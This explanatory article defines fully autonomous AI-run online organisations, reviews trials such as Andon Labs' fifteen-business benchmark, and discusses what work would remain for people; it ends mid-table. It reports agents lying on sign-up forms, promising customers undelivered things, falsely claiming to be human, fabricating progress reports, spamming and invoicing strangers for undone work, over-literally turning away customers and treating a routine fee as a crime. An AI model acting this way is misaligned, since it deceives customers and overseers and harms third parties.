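# Fully autonomous online organisations and the work and oversight left for people

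## What makes an online organisation fully autonomous

A fully autonomous online organisation is a business or other body that operates over the internet without human staff. AI agents do its daily work and manage it. An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email address or a bank account. The few attempts so far are mostly experiments. On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models behave when they run real businesses, launched fifteen at once, five for each of three leading models. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists them, including Same Day Funeral Programs, Translated by Tomorrow and Rescheck Desk.

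Rescheck Desk sold builders the energy-code reports that go with a permit application. Its agent was Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, an account with the payment processor Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email. Once the agent has put up a website and bought advertisements on Google, an order goes roughly like this. A builder clicks on an advertisement, enters the details of a house and pays by card. The agent reads the order and may start a *sub-agent*, an agent with a narrower job, to do the calculations and draft the report. It checks the draft, emails it to the builder within the experiment's 24-hour limit, and deals with any complaint or refund. Stripe pays the money into the business's bank account, and the agent can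 spend it on more advertising. Rescheck Desk made four sales in just over three days, for $316, but lost $134 overall. The other fourteen businesses also lost money.

The models worked through a *harness*, the software that gives models their tools, memory, roles and rules. Andon Labs' harness is called Pion. Earendil's *Pi, Minimal and Performant* (2026) reports that the data company Databricks compared coding agents on its own engineers' tasks and found that the harness had a dramatic effect on both cost and quality. Earendil makes Pi, a harness that did well in the comparison. The results of an AI-run business therefore reflect both the model and the harness. The business also has an *owner*, the person or body that sets its direction and receives the profit. Rescheck Desk's owner was Andon Labs, which put up the money and wrote the rules: no unsolicited sales messages, easy refunds, and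 nothing that a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.

### Execution, management and direction

An organisation's work falls into three layers. *Execution* is doing the tasks, such as calculating a builder's report. *Management* is assigning and coordinating those tasks, such as starting a sub-agent or choosing the advertising budget. It also includes *verification*, which is checking whether a piece of work is correct and serves its purpose. *Direction* is deciding what the organisation is for and what it may never do. An online organisation is fully autonomous when no people take part in execution or management, even if a person still directs it.

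In Andon Labs' Pion, the user sets a general course and a supervising agent, Andonos, distributes the work to other agents and reports back, according to the Russian news report *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026). The user can step in at any level but does not have to. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an earlier trial at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, in which one agent ran a vending kiosk and a second acted as its chief executive.

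Management scholars define it in much the same way. In *AI is the Strategy*, Bohnsack and de Wet (2025) describe an "autonomous business model" in which agents carry out the firm's core activities, people rarely intervene, and the system adjusts itself to what it learns from the market. They compare this to a self-driving car, whose passenger still picks the destination and can take over in an emergency. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree and describe four stages towards it. In the first, people decide and do everything. In the second, AI supports their decisions. In the third, agents lead operations while people supervise and step in selectively. In the fourth, people keep only high-level strategy and governance.

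Strategy could belong to either management or direction. In 2025 the consulting firm BCG imagined an "AI-only firm" with an AI chief executive that sets overall strategy, while human founders define the mission and sign the documents. It is sensible to follow that division and treat strategy as management and the mission as direction. The agents in Andon Labs' experiment thought up their own businesses, so the owner's direction was little more than "make a profit" and a short list of rules.

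Agents given little direction have to interpret a lot for themselves. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's model in the experiment, read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, and that Andon Labs attributed the model's first place to a calculation that doing nothing was most profitable. Nobody had given Astra authority to decide what its businesses were for, but in practice it partly decided this by how it interpreted its instructions.

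### Whether agents should set the direction too

Giving the agents full control of the organisation's direction would be a further step, and people who build these systems disagree about it. D'Souza, a company founder, argues for it in *Principals* (2026). He uses "agent" in the older sense of anyone who acts on another's behalf. The *principal* is the party the agent acts for, and is responsible for any damage. D'Souza argues that business depends on trust, and that people trust only a party that can take responsibility. An agent cannot take responsibility, because it passes to the principal. D'Souza concludes that AI will not reach its full economic value until some AI systems become principals.

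D'Souza's main example is a Canadian case from 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could book at full price and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had said, but a tribunal made it pay. The case supports the premise about responsibility better than the conclusion. The customer got his money because a company with assets was liable for what the chatbot said, and no AI principal was needed. D'Souza also remarks that the chatbot had nothing to lose by being wrong. If that is the problem, an AI principal would need its own property to lose.

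AI systems that acquire their own property are close to what Andon Labs set out to detect. In its launch statement for Pion, given in French in *Andon Labs lance Pion*, the company says autonomous companies are not a bad thing as long as a human controls them and the model is *aligned*, meaning that it pursues the aims people intended for it. Such companies would make goods and services far cheaper, but a misaligned AI could run one to accumulate money for goals it had set itself. D'Souza's scheme would use an AI's assets to make it answerable, whereas in this scenario they would make it dangerous. Which effect is larger depends on how sure people can be of the AI's goals.

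Current law is an obstacle to AI systems acting as principals. An AI system can work inside a *legal entity*, a body such as a company that can legally own property, make contracts and be sued. But according to BCG, no jurisdiction recognised AI systems as legal persons in 2025, so they could not lead a company or sign a binding document.

### Buterin's classification

The debate about organisations that run themselves began well before language models could use a browser. It started around blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can rewrite them. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, tried to clarify the terms. He defined an organisation as a set of property plus a protocol, meaning rules for how its members deal with one another and when they may use the property.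 He then sorted organisations by what makes the decisions at the centre and what carries out the tasks at the edges.

| | People at the edges | Automation at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| **People at the centre** | Ordinary organisation | Robots, as on an assembly line |
| **Automation at the centre** | Decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) | AI |

A second chart covered bodies with no property of their own to give out as a reward, such as the file-sharing network BitTorrent or a forum of governments like the G8.

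Buterin's ideal decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) lives on the internet, runs by itself, and hires people for whatever it cannot do. He found it hard to define "by itself", because whoever controls all the information behind a decision has in effect made it. Under the test he proposed, a majority combining to get its way is a malfunction in a true DAO but an intended use of an organisation run by people. Bitcoin, which he counted as a DAO, failed this test in 2013. A software mismatch had split its ledger into two branches, and the operators of the large mining pools, who supply much of the computing power that extends the ledger, agreed in a chat room to back one of them. That branch overtook the other after six hours. Bitcoin's users accepted the outcome as legitimate, which meant that people were in charge on that occasion.

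"DAO" has since come to mean an organisation that runs as smart contracts on an existing blockchain, according to the glossary entry *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*. A *smart contract* is a program that holds digital assets and pays them out according to a formula. In Buterin's example, a client locks $500 into a contract for a new website. If the client and developer agree that the site is finished, the program releases the money. If they disagree, a human judge decides after a seven-day wait. The program automates custody and payment, but people still judge whether the website is any good.

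DAOs divide the work between code and members in the same place. The code holds the funds, records who owns how many *tokens* (tradable units that usually carry votes), counts the votes and makes the payments, while members decide what to pay for. The best-known early case was The DAO, a 2016 venture fund that failed within the year. A site devoted to it, daowiki, described the fund as governed by a program and directed by investors' votes. By Buterin's collusion test, an organisation whose token holders vote on each proposal is hardly autonomous at all, because it is meant to let a majority get its way.

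An autonomous online organisation belongs in the table's last cell, with automation at the centre and at the edges, but the fit is imperfect. Buterin took an AI in that cell to be completely autonomous, and his centre covers both management and direction. In an organisation like Rescheck Desk, the agents handle management, but an owner provides direction.

### Close relatives

With three layers instead of two places, the kinds of organisation that people most often confuse with it come apart.

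| | Execution | Management | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated factory | Machines | People | People |
| One-person company with AI tools | Agents and the founder | The founder | The founder |
| DAO | Mostly people; code makes payments | Votes and fixed rules | Token holders |
| AI manager with human staff | People | Agents | Owner |
| Autonomous online organisation | Agents | Agents | Owner |

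Bohnsack and de Wet explicitly exclude factories, because an assembly line automates tasks while people still make the large decisions and coordinate the work. Their main example, the Israeli start-up Swan AI, is a very small company that comes close to full autonomy without reaching it. Its three founders set out in 2025 to reach $30 million in yearly recurring revenue with more than twenty agents and no further hires. The agents it sells find potential customers, write to them and book meetings. People at Swan still develop the system, check its quality and win clients, so much of the management remains human. A business whose lone founder assigns tasks to AI tools all day is not fully autonomous either, for the same reason.

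Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is the reverse case, in which management is automatic but people handle much of the execution. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and charge of two human employees.

The software company Replit promotes a looser idea, the "self-driving company". *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company* (Masad, 2026) describes firms in which people set the goals, exercise judgement and stay accountable, while agents do the work and ask for approval at set boundaries. Passing a decision up to a person in this way is called *escalation*. Replit already counts itself as a self-driving company and employs engineers, designers and support staff, so the term does not mean a company without people.

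### Hard cases

Whether an online organisation is fully autonomous depends on which decisions its owner makes more than on how many. An owner who decides each week whether the business may enter a new market is giving direction, and the organisation can still be fully autonomous. An owner who has to release each week's payments is managing the business, even if that is the only decision they make. A practical test is whether orders still go out and suppliers still get paid while the owner is on holiday. If they don't, the owner is part of the management.

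Freelancers are harder to classify. A workable approach is to distinguish buying a standard service that anyone can buy, such as hosting or parcel delivery, from paying a person to do the organisation's own work to its instructions. An agent that commissions a freelance translator for each order at a translation business has automated only the management, as in Luna's shop, but with freelancers instead of employees. Buterin expected a DAO to hire people and, in his model of the firm, counted suppliers as equivalent to employees. On that view, hardly any business is free of human labour, since the web host and the bank have staff too. Counting only employees is just as unhelpful, because it ignores outsourced work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Organizations Will Produce in an Autonomous Future* listed the drinks-container firm BottleKeeper among its examples because it had no employees,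 then explained that outside companies did the work that still needed people.

Andon Labs' vending machines are a borderline case of full autonomy. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) describes agents that make every business decision for seven machines in company offices, including stock, prices and suppliers. The agents can pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and restocking. The fee is a good idea because it records the human labour in the accounts. But the organisation is still an AI manager with hired human workers, who work for the company that runs the experiment.

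An owner may also stop monitoring the organisation. Its execution and management don't change, so it is as autonomous as before. The agents keep following the last instructions they received, so direction has not formally passed to them either. But the owner has lost *overview*, which means knowing an organisation's aims, assets, commitments, risks and recent changes well enough to redirect or stop it. The owner still has access but no longer knows when to intervene. An extreme case is what Buterin called an autonomous agent, a program that can keep running without any human knowing that it exists. He gave the computer virus as an existing example and imagined a hosting service that uses its profits to rent new servers and installs copies of itself on them.

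### Testing a claim of autonomy

Start-ups have commercial reasons to call their products autonomous. Y Combinator's *Naive*, a launch notice written by the vendor, promises AI employees that have their own bank accounts and sign up for services "as themselves", with no human in the loop. Four questions help to judge such claims.

An agent's "own" account normally has a human signature behind it, because banks, landlords and most websites expect to deal with a person or a legal entity. An agent that opens accounts "as itself" may be doing so by giving false details. In Andon Labs' experiment, Faisal reports, Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates when signing up for services. Fable refused to do this, and Astra would not accept terms of service on a business's behalf. Neon was the most independent of the three partly because it completed steps that the others passed to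 a human.

An online organisation's autonomy depends partly on who controls its spending. Management stays with the agent if its card has a fixed balance, but not if a person must approve each purchase. It also matters who pays for the models. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and an order to make as much money as possible. Together they spent about $360 on real-world purchases and about $2,800 on running the models. The model bill was more than their combined $2,100 in starting money, so someone else was paying part of it.

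**Who repairs failures?** In the same trial, the agent running on the model Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that providers blocked it. It then started invoicing strangers for work it had not done. People at Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and disabled the accounts. Repair can also be less visible. An engineer who rewrites an agent's instructions after each bad week is managing the business, even if the company says on its website that nobody does. The line between autonomy and human management blurs easily. Faisal's account describes the experiment as allowing no human help, but also reports that Astra filed 21 requests for it.

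**How long does it run unattended?** Anthropic let a model run a small shop in its office and, in explaining why, argued that models' economic usefulness depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human intervention. Duration is easy to measure, but idle time can easily inflate it. When Bottleneck Labs left its agents alone for 72 hours, nearly all of them chose to spend most of that time in a sleep state, one for more than 40 hours straight. A better measure is how long an organisation goes between human interventions while customers are ordering and things are going wrong.

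## How well AI-run online businesses do today

AI agents can now think up a product, build a shop for it and sometimes sell it, but they lost money in nearly every trial with a reported profit figure. The most direct evidence is Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, released on 5 December 2026.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses. Each business had $1,000 and the same banking and web tools, and the agents chose what to sell. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages, so the agents had to attract strangers in other ways. Faisal reports that all twelve sales came through Google advertisements. The table combines Faisal's averages with Andon Labs' results for each business.

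| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Fable made almost all the sales. Two orders for funeral programmes brought in $338 and four energy-code reports brought in $316, so its other five orders totalled only about $44. Fable spent about $1,710 (its revenue plus its losses) and earned roughly 41 cents for each dollar spent, compared with about 9 cents for Neon.

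Of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, Fable would have roughly broken even instead of losing money. Its 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, which at the higher rate would have produced about 26 sales and, at its average order of $63, about $1,640 in revenue. This crude estimate ignores the cost of the models and assumes that the extra customers would have bought the same mix of things. The 4% figure may also be a harsh standard, since a new shop run by a person would probably not reach it in its first few days either.

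How much human help the agents had is less clear, because Faisal's account mentions both a ban on help and 21 requests for it from Astra. The most likely explanation is that the ban covered running the business, and that a person was available for steps an agent could not or would not take, such as accepting a website's terms of service, which Astra refused to do. On this reading, nobody chose a product for the agents or rescued a failing shop, but people did a little of the hands-on work for Astra and Fable, so their businesses fell slightly short of full autonomy. Faisal doesn't say how many of the 21 requests a person carried out.

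Neon needed less help, partly because it was willing to invent birth dates on sign-up forms. A benchmark that deducted points for each request for help would have rewarded Neon for lying. Neon also promised customers things it did not yet have.

### Why the winner sold nothing

Astra came first because the benchmark ranks models by average profit. Every business lost money, so the surest way to score better was to spend less, and an agent that spent none of its $1,000 would have beaten all fifteen.

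The short duration strengthens this effect. A new shop pays for its website and advertising immediately, while reviews, repeat orders and knowledge of which advertisements work come later. Suppose that $100 of advertising brings in $40 of profit on sales within three days and another $90 over the next two months. The advertising is worth buying because it earns $30 overall, but a 77-hour test records a $60 loss. A model that is good at business will spend nothing if it accounts for the scoring, as will a bad one that accounts for its own weakness, so the ranking doesn't show which is better.

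Astra seems to have been closer to the second kind. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports Andon Labs' view that Astra's conclusion about doing nothing came more from pessimism than from data. Astra also did not act on that conclusion consistently. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, then turned away some of the customers who came, which is a mistake under almost any scoring rule. One of these customers was a Santa actor who was available within the 24-hour delivery limit.

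With only five businesses per model, one shop can change a model's average a lot. Same Day Funeral Programs, one of Fable's five, had the highest revenue of all fifteen businesses and the largest loss. Without it, Fable's average loss would have been about $128 instead of $203. Timing also mattered, since the trial began at the end of November, when some products sell unusually well and others hardly at all.

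Andon Labs concluded that the leading models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. They cannot yet do so in a business's first three days, but how close they are is harder to judge because the ranking includes no people for comparison. Most people who started a business with $1,000 would probably also be losing money after 77 hours.

### The cost of the models

The reported losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, which gave seven agents 72 hours to make money, that cost was about $2,800, or $400 per agent. At that rate, Andon Labs' fifteen businesses would have cost $6,000 to run, more than twice what they lost and about seven times their revenue. The actual cost may have been very different, because the two trials used different models and harnesses. But even a much smaller bill would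 have exceeded revenue, which averaged only $55 per business.

Including these costs might have widened Astra's lead. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that Astra cost about 5% as much per task as Fable on one test of professional work. Astra also cost less than a third as much as its predecessor on the same test. If costs keep falling like this, the cost of running the models may be the first of these problems to disappear.

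Advertising costs would remain. Bottleneck Labs' trial, which did not ban unsolicited messages, gives some idea of what agents do when they can avoid those costs. The seven agents sent 2,797 emails and bought so little advertising that it appeared only 76 times. Their websites had eleven real visitors, none of whom became customers. The only revenue was $5 that the agent running on Grok 4.5 had paid itself.

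Grok's agent collected email addresses from an online forum where people look for work and used them to promote a CV-rewriting service. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. The agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350. According to its reasoning log, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided that this was "a legitimate sales action". In Andon Labs' trial, the typical failure was a bad advertising budget, which hurt only the owner. That trial's ban on unsolicited messages probably explains part of the difference, although its models were also newer.

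### Earlier attempts

Andon Labs began with a simulation, the first Vending-Bench, in early 2025. In it, a model ran a vending machine for as long as it could. Most models did well in some runs and failed in others. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the machine's ordinary daily fee as a financial crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The models failed more because they lost track of the situation over a long period than because any single decision was hard.

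Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second, harsher version of the simulated market, which runs for a simulated year with daily fees, late deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Each model's score is its average over five runs. A model can now stay coherent for the whole year, so the simulation tests business sense better than its predecessor did. It still does not test whether real customers would want what the agent sells.

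In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up Project Vend, a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its AI agent, Claudius, sold merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes. According to Observer, it lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into steep discounts. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated the vending agent there into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

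In a third experiment, the journalist Evan Ratliff tried to build a whole company. In 2025 he founded HurumoAI, a start-up in which he was the only human and AI agents held the other posts. Ratliff wrote in *Wired* that the agent serving as technology chief phoned him with progress reports on user tests that had never happened. When he mentioned a company outing in passing, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning it, until they had used up the credit that paid for them. Otherwise they mostly did nothing unless prompted. They eventually produced a working prototype of an app that wastes time on the internet on the user's behalf.

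Some of these failures have become rarer. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the vending machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that a year on he doubted humans could do much better. Petersson has an interest in saying so, since his company describes its field as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" in its profile on its investor's website (Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*). But the company has been open about its losses. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* reports that in September 2026 it acknowledged that the projects running on its Pion platform, which include its vending machines, were still losing money. Its San Francisco shop was down $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*.

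Petersson's remark is consistent with the losses. A vending machine in an office has a small market and thin margins, and a person might lose money on it too. It is also an easy business for an agent, because the owner has already chosen the product category and the location, and customers walk past every day, whereas an online business has to find them.

Other failures persist in milder forms. Neon's promises to customers resemble the invented progress reports at HurumoAI. Bottleneck Labs' agents were inactive for most of their 72 hours, much as Ratliff's agents had waited for prompts.

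### Businesses that already had customers

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, bought businesses that already had customers and so did not have to find a first one. In its Steve-001 harness, a group of agents runs three small digital businesses, while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. The agents use a model of the business, written as code, to estimate how an action such as an advertising campaign would affect sales and costs. After the action, they compare the forecast with the result and adjust the model.

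Skyfall first practised on games. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in late 2025 the company published an amusement park simulator in which human players did several times better than the leading AI agents. In July 2026 Skyfall announced a plan to buy a small business for up to $1 million and double its revenue within six months.

By Skyfall's own figures, given to Stanciuc before the November 2026 launch, one business has already passed that target, with monthly revenue up 127.7%. The second business's revenue was 3% below its level when it was bought, and the third business was too new to assess. In its press release, Skyfall AI reports growth of 2.3 times "over the last quarter" for the first business and says the second's revenue has stabilised after five years of decline.

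These are the best results anyone has reported for agents running online businesses, but they do not show how much the agents contributed. The percentages come without dollar amounts. If the first business earned $1,000 a month when Skyfall bought it, one new corporate client could have doubled its revenue. Some of the growth may also have come before the agents took over, because the figures cover a three-month quarter and Skyfall had been running its first two businesses on Steve for "over two months".

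We also don't know what would have happened without the agents. Owners often sell small software businesses because they have lost interest, and a new owner who spends time and money on one may improve it quickly by any method. A fair comparison would be with similar businesses that people bought at the same time and ran on the same budget. The second business's 3% fall in a little over two months could simply be its old decline continuing, since a company losing 17% of its revenue a year loses about 3% every two months. Skyfall says that new customers are arriving after a period with none, which is a better sign, but it doesn't say how many.

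Revenue also leaves out costs. A business can double its sales by spending two dollars on advertising for every extra dollar it takes in, and Fable's businesses did something close to that. Steve's costs include the models and the time of Skyfall's engineers. Any repairs the engineers make also reduce Steve's autonomy, because repairs count as management. Only a log of every human intervention could show how often they made them. Steve has changed its own rules to settle a deadlock between two of its agents, so at least some repairs need no engineer.

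Skyfall planned to publish a dashboard for each business with its goals, metrics, decisions and changes to the harness, which would be more than most companies in this field offer. But it would withhold the businesses' names, so outsiders could not check the figures against customers' experience or the companies' earlier accounts.

The company also announced $2 million to buy five more start-ups, which would run "completely autonomously" on Steve. According to the same press release, a human owner makes the business-critical decisions. "Completely autonomously" is a fair description only if those decisions exclude routine matters such as refunds and everyday spending.

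### Listen's "zero-person business"

Human approval played a larger part in a July 2026 experiment at Listen Labs, a company that sells customer interviews conducted by AI. According to the company's *Our intern built the first zero-person business*, an intern, Veer, told an agent that it was "an autonomous founder-agent" and should create a viral app using Listen's interviews. Veer gave it no product idea, but the company required the app to use the latest image models. Over two weeks the agent ran 2,000 interviews and worked through 100 concepts. It repeatedly built something, tested it with real people and fixed what they disliked. The result was StyleFits, an AI personal stylist that Listen describes as "simple and a bit janky" and that has hundreds of paying customers.

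People opened the advertising account, connected the payment system and approved the spending. Opening an account is a one-time task, like the setup Andon Labs did for its agents, but approving spending recurs. If everyone at Listen had gone on holiday, the advertising would have stopped once the approved money ran out. By that test StyleFits had human managers, even if they made few decisions, and "zero-person" is a better description of how the app was made than of how the business was run.

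Listen also gave the agent more market research than most founders have, with an average of 20 interviews per concept. A founder outside the company would have had to pay for these interviews. Listen reports the number of customers but not the profit, so it is unclear whether StyleFits would have covered this cost. The experiment was also good publicity for Listen's interviews.

Even so, hundreds of customers is a much better result than the twelve sales that Andon Labs' fifteen businesses made between them. Listen's agent had more time and more help, so it is impossible to say how much the interviews contributed. But the agent found out what people wanted before trying to sell to them at scale, whereas the agents in the 77-hour test mostly found out by paying for advertisements. If the interviews made the difference, some of the weakness of AI-run businesses comes from how people set them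 up.

### Why success at tasks does not add up to a business

The same models do much better on tests of professional work. In OpenAI's November 2026 results, reported by IBTimes UK, Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step assignments, under a rule that gives partial credit. It also passed more than twice as often as Fable on a test of legal work in which an invented citation brings a score of zero. OpenAI makes Astra, and the first comparison is slightly uneven because Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113. In Andon Labs' trial, however, Fable had made eleven sales within three weeks and Astra had made none.

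One reason is that the task in a test is already defined. Each legal assignment in OpenAI's comparison comes with a detailed brief, and the model has to find the relevant facts and apply them. In a business, someone has to decide what to sell and to whom, and notice when those choices were wrong. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He admits that some people like the model, and his evidence is mostly users' impressions. But his description fits an agent that read a delivery rule so strictly that it refused the customers the rule was meant to serve.

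Profit also depends on more than good work. Rescheck Desk spent about $450 to win four orders, or about $112 each, and charged $79 per order. Even if every energy-code report had been perfect, the business would still have lost $33 an order. To make money, it needed cheaper clicks, a higher price or a website that persuaded more visitors to buy. A model that wrote better reports would not have directly improved any of these, although satisfied builders might eventually have come back.

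The Remote Labor Index resembles paid work more closely than most tests do. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from real freelance projects, such as designing a product or producing an animation, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved a great deal since, so that result is a poor guide to how current ones would do. The index also covers only part of running a business, because each project starts after a client has been found, has explained what they want and has agreed to pay.

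Another difficulty is reliability. In a test on real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI. If every question were equally hard and every attempt independent, this would mean about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. At that rate, a process of twenty such steps, with nobody checking, would go right only about 15% of the time.

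This calculation is too pessimistic because a business can catch many of its mistakes. Fable could check a sub-agent's draft before sending it to a builder, and a refund settles many of the errors that get through. But the calculation may also be too optimistic, because real errors are not independent. A model that misreads a certain kind of spreadsheet will probably misread it every time, and a second copy of the same model may approve the result, so checking helps less than the calculation implies.

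Mistakes in a business also carry over into the next day, whereas a model that fails one benchmark question starts the next afresh. Once email providers had blocked Qwen's agent, it could not reach even the people who might have wanted its service, and it turned to invoices instead. A test that scored each step separately would have missed most of the damage, because each step followed from the one before.

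## Which work would be left for people, and what it would pay

Many of the weaknesses of today's AI-run businesses may be temporary. Even if agents became at least as good as people at nearly every online task, including finding customers, work could still go to people because a law or platform required a human, the task needed a body, customers wanted a person, or machine time was worth more elsewhere. These reasons differ in how well they would hold as AI became better and cheaper, and in how much the work would pay.

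The economist Daniel Susskind considers an even more extreme case, in which machines are more productive than people at every useful task. He argues three limits on automation would remain. *General equilibrium limits* arise because machine time has value in other uses, *preference limits* from a taste for things that people make or do, and *moral limits* from the belief that humans ought to make certain decisions. Susskind thinks each limit has a weakness and does not expect them to guarantee everyone a well-paid job.

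### Rules that require a person

An AI system cannot yet own a company or sign a contract, so a person has to. Better AI would not by itself remove rules like this, because they don't depend on AI being worse than people, but it would make them more of a nuisance. If agents could set up a business in ten minutes, a three-day wait for a signature would be the slowest step, and owners would press for a change in the law or register somewhere with looser rules.

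The rules may also create very little work. If signing a business's documents took five minutes a month, one full-time person could sign for almost 2,000 businesses. Pay would depend on who the law allowed to sign. If any adult could do it, competition would keep fees low, apart from some compensation for the legal risk. Fees could be high if the law required a licensed professional, but few people would earn them.

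Some rules last longer because moral beliefs support them. Many people think that a human judge should pass sentence, or that a human should decide whether to fire a weapon. Susskind points out that people who want a human judge because human judges explain their decisions better should reconsider once AI systems give better explanations. That argument doesn't apply to people who think that only a person should ever judge another person, although Susskind expects even this view to come under strain as the machines' results improve. Little of an online business's work raises such moral objections, and few people would think it wrong, for example, for software to calculate the insulation in a house.

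### Work that needs a body

Most online organisations can avoid physical work or buy it as a standard service, such as parcel delivery. Physical work matters here mainly because people could move into it once agents did the online jobs. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some of it for at least several decades. Their examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

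This protection lasts only while robots are worse or more expensive than people, but they can remain more expensive long after the technology works. Susskind mentions robots that fold laundry more productively than people do but cost far more than a cleaner. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite a 2024 study estimating that, for tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Online work probably has less of this protection, because an agent needs no new equipment on site and the cost of running one is already falling fast.

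Pay for physical work could also fall before robots start doing it. If agents took over most office work, many former office workers would retrain as electricians and carers, and the extra competition would hold wages down.

### Customers who want a person

Susskind gives three reasons why people may prefer a human. They may find something beautiful because a person made it, they may admire achievement by human standards, or they may want someone to share their feelings. His example of achievement is chess, which by 2022 was more popular than at any time since the 1970s, even though a computer had beaten the world champion in 1997. But popularity doesn't create many jobs if one match between two players can entertain millions. A nurse or a teacher can look after only a few people at a time, so a preference for human care would support far more work.

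On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the economist Alex Imas used the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. He expects spending to move there as machines make other things cheap. Fortune (2026) describes two sets of experiments behind this view. In the first, with Kristóf Madarász, people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical good once they learned that a random group of others could not buy it. In the second, with Graelin Mandel, this premium shrank sharply when AI had helped make the product, because people assumed that anyone could produce more of it. Buteau's *Lessons from Alex Imas* reports that exclusivity raised bids for human-made artwork by 44%, and that the doubling in the earlier work appeared only in some versions of the experiment.

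Artwork is a favourable case for human work, because buyers often care who made it and whether anyone else has one. In an essay listed as MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?*, Imas writes that before industrialisation it was hard to separate a product from its maker. Online, the buyer usually doesn't meet the seller. A builder who orders an energy-code report wants the permit office to accept it, and cares who wrote it only if the office requires a qualified person. A family ordering a funeral programme might prefer a person to choose the words, but a business that delivers programmes the same day probably attracts customers who care most about speed. AI can also take on work that involves personal taste, since people already pay for StyleFits, Listen Labs' AI stylist. But many of them would probably never have hired a human stylist, so the app may have taken little work from anyone.

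Buyers who do want a human also have to know that they are getting one. An agent can claim to be a person at no cost, as Claudius did when it said it had a blue blazer. If customers can't tell the difference, an honest human seller can't charge extra for being human. A named seller's reputation, a live conversation or an inspection scheme could provide some proof, but each costs money, which may be worth spending for a portrait or a eulogy but hardly for a product description. The preference for people would therefore do little to help most people who work anonymously online. It is much stronger where customers are paying for the person's presence, as in a music lesson or a concert.

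The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that even personal services are secure. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He thinks enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. Thompson and colleagues reply that no amount of computing could replace an athlete, because spectators pay to see human struggle. They are right about sport, but the argument is less clear for therapy. A patient who mainly wants to recover may choose the AI if it offers better treatment, while one who wants another person to share their grief may still prefer a human. Tastes can also change, and Susskind thinks people might one day value music because an AI composed it.

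### The comparative-advantage argument

People might still have work even if customers didn't care who did it. The argument comes from the theory of international trade, where a country that is worse at producing everything can still gain by specialising in what it is least bad at. Susskind's illustration is the footballer Lionel Messi, who should not give up football to knit even if he is secretly the world's fastest knitter. Applied to agents and people, the argument has four premises:

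1. Machine time is limited, so an hour that a machine spends on one task is lost to others.
2. People are less far behind machines at some tasks than at others.
3. Customers want more than one kind of work.
4. Bringing in a person costs less than the machine time it frees.

An economy produces more if people do the tasks at which they are least far behind machines, even though machines are better at those tasks too.

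| | Research per hour | Customer support per hour | Research given up for each unit of support |
|---|---|---|---|
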